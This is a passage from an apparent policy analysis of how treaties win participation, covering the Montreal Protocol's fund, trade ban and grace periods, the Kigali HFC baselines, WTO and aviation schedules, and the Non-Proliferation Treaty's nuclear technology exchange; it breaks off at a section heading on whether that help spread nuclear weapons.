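In 2023 the parties agreed on a budget of just under $1 billion, the largest ever, according to the think tank IISD's *ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*. A technical panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for the next budget period, 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Governments meeting in Kigali in November 2026 settled on $695 million. Only $360 million of this is new money, and the other $335 million is left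 over from earlier contributions, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the office that serves the treaty's members.

In 1990 the donors promised almost as much as the working group thought necessary, but in 2026 they agreed to between two-fifths and three-fifths of the estimate. This is partly because donors are reluctant to add to a balance that recipients have not spent. Bargaining power has probably shifted too. In 1990 China and India could stay out of the treaty and build CFC plants. Now every large developing country has joined, has converted much of its industry and would gain little by returning to the old chemicals.

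The fund also set a precedent whose cost to donors appears in none of these budgets. The United States at first opposed the fund because it feared that developing countries would demand the same arrangement elsewhere. Negotiators added a clause stating that the fund did not prejudge arrangements for other environmental problems, but it made little difference. DeSombre writes that by 2000, every major global environmental agreement negotiated since had included some provision for developing countries' incremental costs. DeSombre also points to a moral hazard, since governments that expect someone else to pay later may put off measures they would otherwise have taken.

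### The trade ban, substitutes and the fund

The Montreal Protocol paid members and also penalized countries that did not join. Under Article 4, members had to stop importing the main CFCs and halons from non-parties from 1990, and stop exporting to them from 1993. They also had to list products containing these chemicals, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of them from non-parties. Later they would consider whether to restrict goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronic parts cleaned with CFCs. Members could exempt a non-party from the restrictions if they found that it was fully complying with the controls.

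The ban gave countries that used CFCs but did not make them a strong reason to join, because they would lose most of their suppliers if they stayed outside the treaty. This helps explain why some developing countries joined before the fund existed. They may also have expected money to follow, though nobody had promised them any.

The ban was a weaker threat to countries that could make the controlled chemicals themselves. China and India could supply themselves and sell to other countries outside the treaty, and DeSombre argues that a rival trading bloc could have formed around them and undermined it. Mexico was the only developing country with its own production that signed at the start. China and India knew about the ban from 1987 but refused to join until the fund was on offer. This timing is the strongest evidence that the money mattered.

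Still, the ban put some pressure on China, which wanted to expand its exports. Members would eventually refuse its refrigerators and other goods if they contained CFCs. In a 2003 study quoted by Tieszen, Zhao and Ortolano acknowledge other reasons for China's ratification but call the fund the "dominant incentive". That seems right, although the Chinese government had good reason to stress the money while it was bargaining for more. The London package also contained equal votes and the technology clause, so nobody knows whether $240 million without them would have been enough.

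DeSombre also credits the fund with bringing in Brazil in 1992, but UNEP lists Brazil as a party at the June 1990 meeting, before the fund began. So even a large developing country could join without a firm promise of payment.

DeSombre disputes another common explanation for the protocol's success, that chemical companies already had substitutes for CFCs in 1987 and the treaty therefore required little of anyone. The American manufacturer DuPont had stopped research on most substitutes at the start of the 1980s and resumed it only in 1986, when an international agreement looked likely. Many substitutes later sold for five to ten times the price of CFCs, and companies invested in them because regulation guaranteed customers. The United States also taxed CFCs from 1990, and by the middle of the decade the tax had tripled the price of many ozone-depleting chemicals there. The substitutes were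 therefore partly a result of the treaty, and they then reduced the cost of bringing in everyone else.

Much of the fund's money went on equipment, chemicals and expertise from companies in developed countries. Some of each contribution therefore returned to the donors' own industries, which made donors more willing to pay. In Bayer and Urpelainen's model, this kind of private benefit leads more donors to take part.

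The small number of important producers also made the problem easier. Backers had to win over two large states, China and India, which were poorer than the donors and much less worried about the ozone layer. This is close to the case in which theory predicts that side payments work best. The fund won over these two producers, which could have defied the ban. Once they had joined, no rival bloc was left, and the ban became much more effective against the countries still outside because they had few places to buy CFCs.

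*Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner 2016) studies this kind of chain reaction. In Wagner's model, each government decides in every period whether to join a treaty, and the net benefit of membership rises over time, so governments differ mainly in when they join. When a country joins, its pollution cuts give outsiders more to free-ride on, and so a reason to wait, while its trade restrictions give them a reason to join sooner. Wagner uses the dates countries ratified the Montreal Protocol to estimate which effect was stronger and by how much, then changes conditions in the model to study where the effect came from.

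That approach can show whether countries influenced one another, which a comparison of treaties with and without funds cannot. If each new member led others to join sooner, the fund deserves some credit even for states that did not need its money as an incentive. Ratification dates are less informative about the fund's own effect, because the first affordable substitutes, the promise of money and the trade restrictions all arrived between 1988 and 1993. A country that joined in 1992 could have been responding to any of them.

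### Illegal CFC-11 from eastern China

A state may join an agreement, accept payment and report full compliance without actually complying. CFC-11 was once a standard ingredient of insulating foam, and the protocol required every country to stop producing it by 2010, apart from small exemptions. A few years before that deadline, China reported that it had stopped production, after the Multilateral Fund had paid it to close plants and convert foam factories. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, an atmospheric scientist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and colleagues reported that global emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012.

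In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. The region emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. The most likely source was new production for foam. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam makers who admitted to using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the alternatives.

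The fund left this temptation in place because it covered the higher price of substitutes only for a transition period, while the obligation to avoid CFC-11 was permanent. A foam maker could save money by cheating in any year after the payments ended. The fund also paid to close known factories, and inspectors could confirm those closures without learning of a small plant opened elsewhere. The American black market in CFCs arose from the same kind of price gap in the 1990s, when tax made legal CFCs at least ten times as expensive as smuggled ones. CFCs were then second only to narcotics in value among the goods smuggled through some US ports.

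The evidence points to private companies and weak local enforcement, not a Chinese government policy of taking the money and then breaking its promise. The government cracked down after the findings appeared, and by 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen back to about their earlier level. China was still receiving money to phase out other chemicals and could have lost it, but public embarrassment and pressure from other governments may have mattered just as much.

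Paying for compliance therefore gave the government reasons to act once others had found the violation, but the finding depended on scientists whose stations happened to be downwind. Much of the world has no comparable coverage. At the Kigali meeting in November 2026, governments discussed new monitoring stations in underrepresented regions, but could not agree on arrangements for the countries that would host them. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they also considered a continuing gap between what countries report and what scientists measure for HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas. They asked for further scientific analysis and encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily.

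## Grace periods and easier schedules

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries an extra ten years to comply, in addition to money from the Multilateral Fund. Backers of a treaty like to offer time because nobody has to fund it. Negotiators have offered it in agreements on refrigerants, customs, patents and aviation. The results have been mixed, since a state can use a delay either to prepare for the rules or to weaken them.

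### What a delay is worth

Suppose that complying with a treaty costs a state 100. If the bill comes due in ten years and the interest rate is 5%, the state can cover it by setting aside about 61 today. If the technology it needs also gets 5% cheaper each year, the bill shrinks to about 60 by then, and 37 is enough:

100 × (0.95 / 1.05)¹⁰ ≈ 37

For the participation condition, this delay has the same effect as a side payment of 63.

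The savings from waiting for cheaper technology depend on other states going first, as rich countries did in phasing out CFCs. If every state waits ten years, those savings will be much smaller.

The delay means that the treaty's backers must put up with ten more years of whatever it restricts. That is easier to accept for a problem that builds up slowly, such as ozone depletion, than for one that changes as fast as AI.

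The state's calculation also changes over time. It sees a cost of 37 when it signs, but ten years later it faces a cost of 60 and can still leave.

### Ten years under the Montreal Protocol

Article 5 of the protocol, in the 1990 version that UNEP publishes, lets a qualifying developing country meet each deadline ten years later than developed countries do. To qualify, a country must use less than 0.3 kg of the main CFCs and halons per person per year, either when it joins or at any time before 1999. The ten years run from the developed countries' fixed deadlines, so a country doesn't get a longer delay by joining late.

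In the meantime the country had to stay below 0.3 kg per person a year. This was a loose limit for poor countries with large populations. A country of a billion people could use 300,000 tonnes a year, more than a third of what the world produced in 1974. India used about 7,000 tonnes in 1997.

The first real obligation was a freeze in July 1999. Each country had to hold its use to a baseline, which was the lower of its 1995 to 1997 average and 0.3 kg per person. Countries that joined in the early 1990s therefore knew that their use several years later would help set their limits.

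Exempt countries also needed somewhere to buy the chemicals. For several of these chemicals, producers in developed countries could exceed their limits by 10% of their 1989 output to supply developing countries, and by 15% once their own phase-out was complete. This gave developing countries less reason to build their own plants, but some production moved to exempt countries anyway. India made 24,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1997, mostly for export, according to Down To Earth's *Ozone protection* (1999). Production later shifted in the same way for HCFCs, the chemicals that first replaced CFCs. China's exports of the most common HCFC held steady or rose in 2019 as developed countries cut production faster.

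### Heister's argument and what happened

Johannes Heister argued in *Who will win the ozone game?* (1993) that the ten-year grace period helped make the Montreal Protocol unstable. He applied the test of subgame perfect equilibrium, under which a state's promise is credible only if the state will still want to keep it when the time comes.

The earlier figures show how a grace period could fail this test. Suppose that leaving the treaty in year ten would cost a state 50 in lost trade and aid. Joining is attractive at first, because ten years of membership cost nothing. But once the state has to pay 60 to stay, leaving is cheaper. Heister also thought that developing countries had failed to use their strong position when bargaining over side payments, and worked out conditions under which payments and sanctions could make cooperation stable.

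Many developing countries missed the 1999 freeze, as Down To Earth reported that September, but none left the treaty. In 2009 Timor-Leste became the last of 196 countries to ratify, making the treaty the first international agreement with worldwide membership, according to *The ozone hole* (2010). González and Zaelke report in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) that the ozone layer should return toward health in the coming decades.

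The fund and the trade ban probably explain much of this. A country that left in 1999 would have lost its payments and most of its suppliers, and by then it could buy substitutes. Both measures existed when Heister wrote, so the argument was too pessimistic about this treaty. It could still be right about a treaty that has a grace period but nothing else to keep members in.

### Separate calendars for HFCs

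When governments agreed in Kigali in 2016 to phase down HFCs, they replaced the uniform ten-year delay with a separate schedule for each group of countries. UNEP's *Annex F* gives the main dates.

| | Developed countries | Developing countries, Group 1 | Developing countries, Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: average HFC use in | 2011–2013 | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| Plus this share of the HCFC baseline | 15% | 65% | 65% |
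| Freeze | none | 2024 | 2028 |
| First cut | 10% in 2019 | 10% in 2029 | 10% in 2032 |
| Last cut | 85% in 2036 | 80% in 2045 | 85% in 2047 |

Group 2 consists of India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states. Group 1 is all the other developing countries, including China. Russia and four other former Soviet states also got a higher baseline and smaller early cuts than other developed countries.

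UNEP's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) says that Group 2 needed more time because some alternatives to HFCs work less well in very hot places. But Mali is in Group 1, so heat can't be the whole explanation, and bargaining clearly mattered too. In July 2016 developed countries wanted developing countries to freeze their HFC use in 2021, while India proposed 2031, according to a comparison by the Shakti Foundation. Down To Earth's *The five baseline proposals submitted at the talks in Vienna* recounts that India later offered to move its baseline forward to 2024–2026 and asked developed countries to do more in return. India ended up with those baseline years and a freeze in 2028.

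Latin American and Pacific island countries had proposed a freeze starting in 2021, but they ended up in the same group as China, which wanted 2025 or 2026. The group's date became 2024, three years later than these countries had proposed. Large groups make a treaty simpler, but they tend to give willing members some of the delay that unwilling members demanded.

The deal also called for a technical review, four or five years before the 2028 freeze, to consider giving Group 2 another two years. *Technical Review of Alternatives Relevant to Group 2 Parties* (Carvalho, Maranion and Walter-Terrinoni, 2024) presented that work to governments in July 2024. Two years later, UNEP still gave 2028 as the freeze date.

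By July 2026, 173 of the Montreal Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment. Pakistan and Saudi Arabia joined only in 2025, three years before their first limit. Azerbaijan, Brunei and Nepal also joined that year, after their freeze date had passed. IIR's *Looking back on 2025* notes that joining late did not change any country's schedule.

### Raising output to raise the baseline

A baseline set in future years rewards a country for using more before the limits begin. Suppose a Group 1 country used one extra tonne of HFCs in each of 2020, 2021 and 2022. Its baseline rose by one tonne, so it can use one extra tonne a year during the freeze, 0.9 from 2029, 0.7 from 2035 and 0.5 from 2040. By the end of 2044, using those three extra tonnes will have raised its total allowance by 16.4 tonnes.

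Some Chinese companies acted on this incentive by hurrying to finish HFC plants before the baseline years so that they could compete for larger quotas, according to CCR's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020). China's annual capacity to make HFC-32, a common air-conditioning refrigerant, grew by 80,000 tonnes in 2019. The companies had also seen prices rise when the government introduced quotas for HCFCs.

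HFC use in developing countries then peaked in 2022 and fell in 2023, which UNEP calls a significant achievement because no limit yet applied. But 2022 was also the last baseline year for Group 1, and use would probably fall right afterward if producers had been building up their baselines. Chinese policy may also explain part of the fall. Inside Climate News reported in *China Moves to Freeze Production of Climate Super-Pollutants* that China stopped allowing new capacity for five major HFCs two years before its deadline. But the rush to build had already happened by then, and the ban protected companies with existing plants from new competitors.

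The baseline formula did even more to loosen the limits. It adds 65% of each country's old HCFC baseline because negotiators expected many HCFC users to switch to HFCs. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA, 2026), the campaign group that investigated China's illegal CFC-11, found that Group 1 countries used only 41% of their HCFC baselines on average in 2020–2022. Of the 84 national HFC plans approved so far, 69 set 2029 limits above the country's average HFC use in the baseline years. Brazil's proposed limit is 10% below its official baseline but 23% above what it used, and Bhutan's is 82% above what it used.

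In 2023, China used HFCs equivalent to 769 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 85% of its cap. EIA's *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants now more than a fifth* calculates that China could increase its use by 45 million tonnes and still comply with the 10% cut in 2029. Almost every Group 1 country has met the 2024 freeze, but this is only weak evidence of restraint because the limits are so loose.

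The baseline years for Group 2 end in December 2026. The United Arab Emirates reported using 149 million tonnes in 2024, over 20% more than India and Brazil combined. EIA calls the growth extraordinary but does not attribute it to the baseline.

India's national rules create a further incentive to build HFC plants. In an April 2026 memorandum, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change barred new HFC capacity after 2027 and said that later production permits would take account of the plants running on January 1, 2028. A factory that opens in 2027 is too late to raise India's baseline, but it could still win its owner a larger share of the permits. However, the company behind one new plant, due to open in 2026, says it is building the plant to secure its gas supply, according to gasworld's *India chemical firm targets rising refrigerant demand with $14m gas plant*.

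Rich countries may have done something similar in the 1980s. *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol* (Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund, 2003) examines how CFC producers in the United States and elsewhere, mainly Europe and Japan, responded to each other's output. Before 1975, producers outside the United States made 1.06 extra tonnes for every extra American tonne. In 1983–1987, while governments negotiated the treaty, those producers made 1.78 extra tonnes. The paper attributes about 200,000 extra tonnes of CFCs, roughly 1% of all CFCs ever made, to producers anticipating the treaty.

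That figure is probably too high. The response had already reached 1.69 in 1975–1982, before negotiations on limits began, so most of the change must have had another cause. The most likely explanation is that the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978 and foreign producers pursued the market. The data also cover only 30 years and treat every country outside the United States as one player.

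Negotiators can prevent this kind of inflation by calculating the baseline from years that have already passed. But that holds a poor country to the low chemical use of years when few of its people could afford refrigerators, which is one reason such countries ask for later years. The Montreal Protocol's per-person ceiling was a compromise that allowed for growth but limited how much a country could gain by inflating its baseline. The Kigali formula has no such ceiling.

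### Schedules that states choose themselves

Negotiators set most of these schedules and had to guess how much time each country needed. Under the World Trade Organization's Trade Facilitation Agreement, which took effect in 2017 and simplifies customs procedures, developing countries set their own. Each country sorts the required reforms into three categories. It carries out Category A reforms when the agreement takes effect, or a year later if it is on the UN's list of least developed countries. It picks a later date for Category B reforms. Category C reforms also have a later date, but the country first needs outside help to build the capacity for them. For example, a country might put publishing its customs rules in Category A and creating a single electronic system for all import paperwork in Category C.

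The customs agreement links obligations to aid more strongly than the Montreal Protocol does. A country that still lacks the capacity for a reform does not have to carry it out, whereas under the Protocol a country that doesn't receive the promised help can delay enforcement but cannot release itself from its obligations. Donors to the customs agreement promise only to facilitate help on mutually agreed terms, so a Category C reform can wait indefinitely. Countries can also extend their deadlines, and the first extension is automatic if it is no longer than 18 months, or three years for the least developed countries.

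A government could easily exploit these terms by claiming to need more time and help than it does. But stalling would hurt its own economy, because faster customs procedures mainly benefit the country that adopts them, whose traders spend less time waiting at the border.

The WTO's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, gives the poorest countries much less reason to hurry. If they enforce patents and copyrights, much of the gain goes to foreign companies, while their own people pay more. The agreement originally gave the least developed countries until 2006 to apply most of its rules. WTO members extended this to 2013, then 2021, and then July 2034, with a separate extension for medicines until 2033. The ten-year delay has grown to more than 38 years, and at 5% interest, a cost of 100 that far away is worth about 15 today. The agreement requires members to grant an extension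 when these countries make a justified request, so they had good reason to expect more time. The delay now works more like an exemption that ends if a country becomes rich enough to leave the UN's list of least developed countries.

### Voluntary first, mandatory later

Airlines must buy offsets for some of their emissions under CORSIA, a scheme run by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. An offset is a credit for cutting emissions elsewhere. According to ICAO, states could choose whether to join the pilot phase (2021–2023) and the first phase (2024–2026). In the second phase (2027–2035), participation depends on how much international air traffic a state had in 2018.

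The rule covers every state with more than 0.5% of that traffic, and also the largest states that together account for 90% of it. The least developed, small island and landlocked developing countries are exempt unless they volunteer (ICAO, *CORSIA Newsletter July 2026*, 2026). Because the traffic data come from a past year, no state can change its figures to avoid the rule.

The emissions baseline is also based on past data. Airlines offset only emissions above 85% of the 2019 level, which for the routes covered in 2024 was about 306 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to GreenAir News. ICAO had originally planned to average 2019 and 2020, but it dropped 2020 after the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. Nobody can manipulate past emissions, but there may still be pressure to change the baseline if it turns out to be inconvenient.

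CORSIA applies to routes between two participating states, whichever airline flies them. An airline based in an exempt state therefore has no advantage over its competitors on a covered route. This avoids much of the problem with refrigerants, where production could move to countries with later deadlines.

The number of states participating in CORSIA rose from 88 in 2021 to 130 in 2026, and will reach 134 in 2027. The mandatory phase therefore adds only four states, although a handful of large ones can matter more than dozens of small ones. The airline industry's trade association expects the scheme to cover about 85% of emissions from 2027, according to Orient Aviation's *IATA marks the 10th anniversary of CORSIA* (2026). The obligation to participate is also fairly weak, because a state can notify ICAO that its own rules differ from an ICAO standard.

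A lenient schedule can also lose the support of states that want to go faster. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed to extend the EU's own carbon market to more international flights from 2029. ICAO objected that airlines could pay twice for the same emissions and that the global scheme could fragment.

### Exemptions or payments?

Grace periods and exemptions are appealing because they are fair to poor states, which usually did less to cause a problem and have less money to fix it. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol required developed countries to cut greenhouse gas emissions by an average of 5.2% from 1990 levels and required no cuts from developing ones. But when poor countries are exempt, cheap cuts there don't happen. If a tonne costs $10 to cut in a poor country and $50 in a rich one, the rich country could pay the poor one $20 to cut it, and both would be better off than if the rich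 country cut its own tonne.

*Side Payments or Exemptions* (Sheeran 2006) makes this case with a model of two countries. An efficient treaty assigns more of the cuts to the country where they are cheaper. If cuts cost the other country more than 2.8 times as much, the low-cost country does better with no treaty, unless it receives a payment. When the countries differ in how much they benefit, a gap of just over 5% is enough to make the one that benefits less refuse.

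In a version where both differ, write *β* for how many times cheaper cuts are in the poor country, and *K* for how many times more the rich country benefits from each tonne. The poor country joins without payment only if

*β* × *K*² ≤ 2

If cuts are 1.5 times cheaper and the rich country benefits 1.2 times as much, the result is 2.16, and the poor country needs a payment. In practice it would probably need a larger one, because Sheeran compares the treaty with having no treaty rather than with free riding on one.

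Sheeran concludes that payments can be both fairer and more efficient than exemptions, as long as the countries that need paying are the poor ones, which isn't guaranteed. One estimate Sheeran cites put climate damage at 4.9% of GDP for India but only 0.2% for China, so by this measure China would have the stronger claim to payment. Sheeran replies that poor countries still value future climate benefits less because they need the income now.

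A country that gives up its exemption in return for payments also risks not receiving them, because it depends on foreign legislatures to provide the money for as long as its costs last. An exempt country gets its benefit automatically. Sheeran admits that it is hard to think of an arrangement as favorable to developing countries as a full exemption, which lets them benefit from others' cuts for free.

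Delaying a state's obligations may only postpone the argument over payment. When India's grace period ran out in 1999, it was the world's second-largest producer of CFCs, and someone had to pay to close its plants. A World Bank team recommended about $250 million in compensation, and Indian industry wanted $450 million. According to Down To Earth, donors were willing to pay only $40 million.

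## Nuclear technology in exchange for restraint

Governments that wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have used technology as their main inducement to other states, offering reactors, fuel, training and medical equipment. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons agreed never to acquire them and to accept inspections, and in return all the members agreed to help one another use nuclear energy peacefully. The treaty now has 191 parties, and several proposals for an AI agency copy this exchange. But nuclear technology is a riskier inducement than money, because a state that receives a reactor also learns some of what it would need to build a bomb.

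### Atoms for Peace

On December 8, 1953, President Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that countries with nuclear material give some of it to a new international agency. The agency would store the material and allocate it for use in electricity generation, medicine and agriculture around the world. The program that followed took the name of the speech, Atoms for Peace.

This reversed American policy. A 1946 law had barred the government from sharing most nuclear technology, even with allies. But the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and Britain tested one in 1952. *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (Hymans 2011) adds that the United States launched the program partly because its attempts to suppress contact among scientists were failing. If other countries were going to learn the science anyway, the United States could at least get a promise in return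 for teaching it.

Congress permitted such deals in 1954. Turkey signed the first in 1955, and dozens of countries followed. Typically, the United States helped a country obtain a small research reactor and supplied uranium to run it. The recipient promised to use both only for peaceful purposes and to let American inspectors check. The Soviet Union made competing offers, sometimes on looser terms.

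When the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957, its tasks were to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear energy and to ensure, as far as it could, that its help served no military purpose. Eisenhower's bank of nuclear material played only a minor role, because suppliers preferred to deal with customers directly, which brought them influence and orders. The inspections were controversial from the start. India argued that they would fall on poor countries that needed outside help, while states with their own uranium and industry would escape them.

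### How safeguards work

The IAEA's inspections and accounting rules, known as safeguards, check that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. A government first declares its material and the design of the plants that hold it. The operators keep accounts, and inspectors compare these with their own measurements, using seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. The basic test is a sum:

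missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 90 kg. It should end with 410 kg. If inspectors find 409 kg, the missing kilogram could be theft or a measurement error. The IAEA assumes that a first bomb takes about 8 kg of plutonium, and a 1% error in weighing this plant's stock would be about 4 kg, half that amount. Safeguards are therefore much more reliable at a small research reactor than at a large plant that handles plutonium in bulk.

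Early safeguards covered only the reactor or fuel that a supplier had sold. Under the NPT, a state without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. But for many years inspectors looked mainly at what governments had declared. In 1991 they learned that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had run a large secret weapons program. The IAEA responded in 1997 with an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but states can choose whether to sign it.

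### How Article IV came to be written

The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the NPT together and chaired the committee that negotiated it. The treaty lets five states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) keep nuclear weapons for the time being and requires every other member to renounce them. West Germany, Italy and Japan worried that inspections and restrictions would let the countries with weapons take over the civilian nuclear market. Developing countries wanted something in return for renouncing nuclear weapons.

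The superpowers' draft of August 1967 recognized a right to develop nuclear energy and to take part in exchanging information, but did not oblige any state to share anything. Mexico proposed that states able to help have a duty to do so. The two chairs accepted a softer version in January 1968. That May, in the final revisions at the UN, they added equipment and materials to the exchange, along with a reference to the needs of developing countries.

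Article IV begins by stating that nothing in the treaty affects its members' "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided they respect the ban on spreading and acquiring weapons. *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (Goodman, 2026) explains that the treaty recognizes this right but does not create it, because states already had it. A state that stayed out would keep the right, so the right gives it no reason to join.

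The real inducement is in the article's other paragraph, in which all members undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological ...". Members in a position to do so must also help develop peaceful applications, especially in member states without nuclear weapons, and the word "especially" is all that gives members an advantage over outsiders.

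In Article V, the drafters also promised members without nuclear weapons the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions at low cost. Engineers at the time hoped to use such explosions to dig canals and release natural gas. No member ever received this service, because the explosions turned out to have little practical use.

### Does anyone have a right to the technology?

Many developing countries read Article IV as a right of access to nuclear technology, and the text gives this reading some support. Suppliers "undertake to facilitate" the exchange, which is more than a promise not to obstruct it. The treaty also does not distinguish ordinary technology from what suppliers call sensitive technology, mainly uranium enrichment and reprocessing. Enrichment makes reactor fuel but can also make uranium for weapons, while reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel.

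The United States holds that no state owes another any particular transfer. Goodman, who worked on nuclear policy at the US State Department for 30 years, supports this view with the negotiating record. The negotiators rejected amendments, proposed by several countries, that would have spelled out rights to fuel technology and duties to supply fuel. American officials also said at the time that Article IV would not override existing export or patent laws. Goodman considers such statements authoritative because the United States was one of the two drafters. This slightly overstates their weight, since the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties gives priority to the text and uses the drafting history mainly to confirm its meaning or resolve an ambiguity.

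Still, the American reading seems right about any particular reactor or plant. The words "fullest possible" let suppliers judge what is possible, much as "every practicable step" did in the ozone treaty. But a supplier that refused all nuclear trade with a law-abiding member would hardly be facilitating exchange, so the obligation must require something.

American officials told other governments during the negotiations, and the Senate in 1968, that the treaty did not prohibit enriching uranium under safeguards. So a member may enrich uranium for peaceful purposes if it is able to, but it can't demand that anyone sell it the equipment.

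### Technical cooperation and who pays for it

The IAEA's technical cooperation program is the most regular benefit that developing countries receive from the exchange. A government proposes projects that fit its national plans, and the agency's board approves a multi-year program. The agency then supplies experts, training and equipment instead of cash. Much of this help is unrelated to electricity. For example, the agency helps hospitals treat cancer with radiation and teaches governments to control insect pests by releasing males sterilized by radiation.

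The program depends largely on a voluntary fund, for which the IAEA sets a target each year and suggests how much each member should give. Some donors also finance particular projects. Projects that the board approves before anyone has agreed to fund them go on a waiting list. The agency pays for safeguards mainly from its regular budget, to which all members must contribute. Funding for inspections is therefore more secure than funding for the benefits that are supposed to make inspections acceptable.

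The IAEA spent $2.5 million on technical assistance in 1968 and $156 million in 2024, according to Goodman. About two-thirds of that 62-fold increase kept pace with prices, population and the agency's growing membership, which leaves real growth of roughly 50%. The Vienna Group of Ten, mostly European states that coordinate their positions on the NPT, counted 146 countries that had taken part in the program by 2024, including 35 that the UN lists as least developed. Divided equally among all 146, the 2024 spending would come to just over $1 million each.

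That money is useful to a cancer hospital, but it is a small payment for a permanent promise not to build nuclear weapons. The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund recently had about twice as much to spend each year. But most governments that joined the NPT had no serious prospect of a nuclear weapon, so they gave up very little and may not have needed any payment.

The assistance is also only partly limited to NPT members. Any IAEA member qualifies, including India, Pakistan and Israel, which have not joined the NPT. Since the treaty opened for signature, some donors have reserved their extra contributions for NPT members, which gives outsiders at least a small reason to join.

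### Sales to outsiders and India's test

For the NPT's first two decades, a state could buy whole nuclear power stations without joining the treaty. Canada sold reactors to India and Pakistan, and an American company built two more in India. West Germany supplied Argentina, and in 1975 it agreed to sell Brazil up to eight reactors along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. France contracted to build two reactors in South Africa in 1976. None of these five buyers belonged to the NPT at the time. The suppliers usually insisted on safeguards for what they sold, but the buyer could run other plants without inspection.

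These sales largely removed the inducement to join the treaty. If a reactor deal is worth 20 to a state and suppliers offer it whether or not the state joins, the 20 appears on both sides of the participation condition and doesn't affect the state's decision. A state that wanted to keep the option of building a bomb was therefore better off outside the treaty.

On May 18, 1974, India exploded a nuclear device that used plutonium from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had agreed to supply in 1956. The United States had provided the heavy water the reactor needed to operate. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement was older than the IAEA and did not provide for international inspections. By calling the test a peaceful explosion, India denied that it had broken its promise.

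The main suppliers responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. By 1977 it had common export guidelines, with stricter controls on enrichment and reprocessing, and it later extended them to equipment with both civilian and military uses. A 1978 US law required most buyers without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. The whole group adopted the same condition in 1992, which closed most of the market to states outside the NPT.

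The new controls also affected states that had joined the treaty and kept their promises. These states had signed when suppliers were freely offering technology, and a few years later a group in which most of them had no vote decided what they could buy. The state that had caused the problem had not joined the treaty. A country could leave the NPT on three months' notice, but leaving would invite suspicion and probably lose it its suppliers altogether. The ozone treaty protected its recipients better, because they had half the votes on the body that spent the money.

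Goodman replies that there is little empirical evidence that export controls have infringed anyone's rights, and that the number of countries with nuclear power has grown from six in 1968 to more than 30. That growth shows suppliers kept selling, but it doesn't measure how many requests they refused or how many governments never asked because they expected a refusal.

Suppliers have offered other benefits to make the restrictions easier to accept. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed guaranteeing fuel to countries that gave up enrichment and reprocessing. This would save a country with a few reactors a great deal of money, since an enrichment plant is expensive and difficult to build. But some governments suspected the real aim was to take away their rights, and they had seen suppliers change the terms before. The IAEA now keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for members whose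 supply fails, without asking them to give anything up.

In 2008, at the urging of the United States, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule requiring safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities. India had tested weapons again in 1998 and had not joined the NPT. In return for the exemption, it placed more of its civilian reactors under inspection, but not its military plants. This set a bad precedent for governments deciding whether restraint was worthwhile.

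### South Korea and Egypt

South Korea and Egypt are the best evidence that nuclear technology could bring states into the NPT. Both signed the treaty in 1968 but put off ratifying it until they wanted reactors.

South Korea was secretly working toward nuclear weapons in the early 1970s. After India's nuclear test, Canada made ratification of the Non-Proliferation Treaty a condition of selling South Korea a reactor, and members of the US Congress wanted to hold back export loans for another one. South Korea ratified in April 1975 but kept its weapons plans and was still trying to buy a reprocessing plant from France. It dropped that purchase early in 1976, after Washington threatened both its nuclear supplies and the wider alliance. The reactors were enough to secure ratification, but stopping the plant took much stronger pressure, including a threat to the alliance, which mattered more to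 South Korea than electricity.

Egypt had said it would not ratify the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty while Israel stayed outside it. In 1974, a month after India's nuclear test, President Nixon offered reactors to both countries, but the deal stalled as Congress grew worried about such exports. Egypt later planned a large nuclear power program and needed American, French or West German suppliers. It ratified the treaty in February 1981, although Israel still had not joined, and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States that June. Reactors were not Egypt's only reason for ratifying, since it had also made peace with Israel in 1979 and was receiving large amounts of American aid.

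None of the reactors that Egypt hoped for in 1981 was built. The government ran short of money and then shelved its plans after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. Russia began building the country's first nuclear power station only in 2022. Egypt stayed in the treaty throughout, which suggests that the consequences of leaving can be serious enough to keep a member in even when it never receives the inducement.

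In both cases the suppliers got a ratification because they had stopped offering the same terms to non-members. The tighter controls that members resented also gave technology its value as an inducement. But these two cases can't explain why most of the treaty's 191 parties joined. Only about 31 countries use nuclear power today, so for most members a reactor was never part of the decision.

### Did the help spread nuclear weapons?

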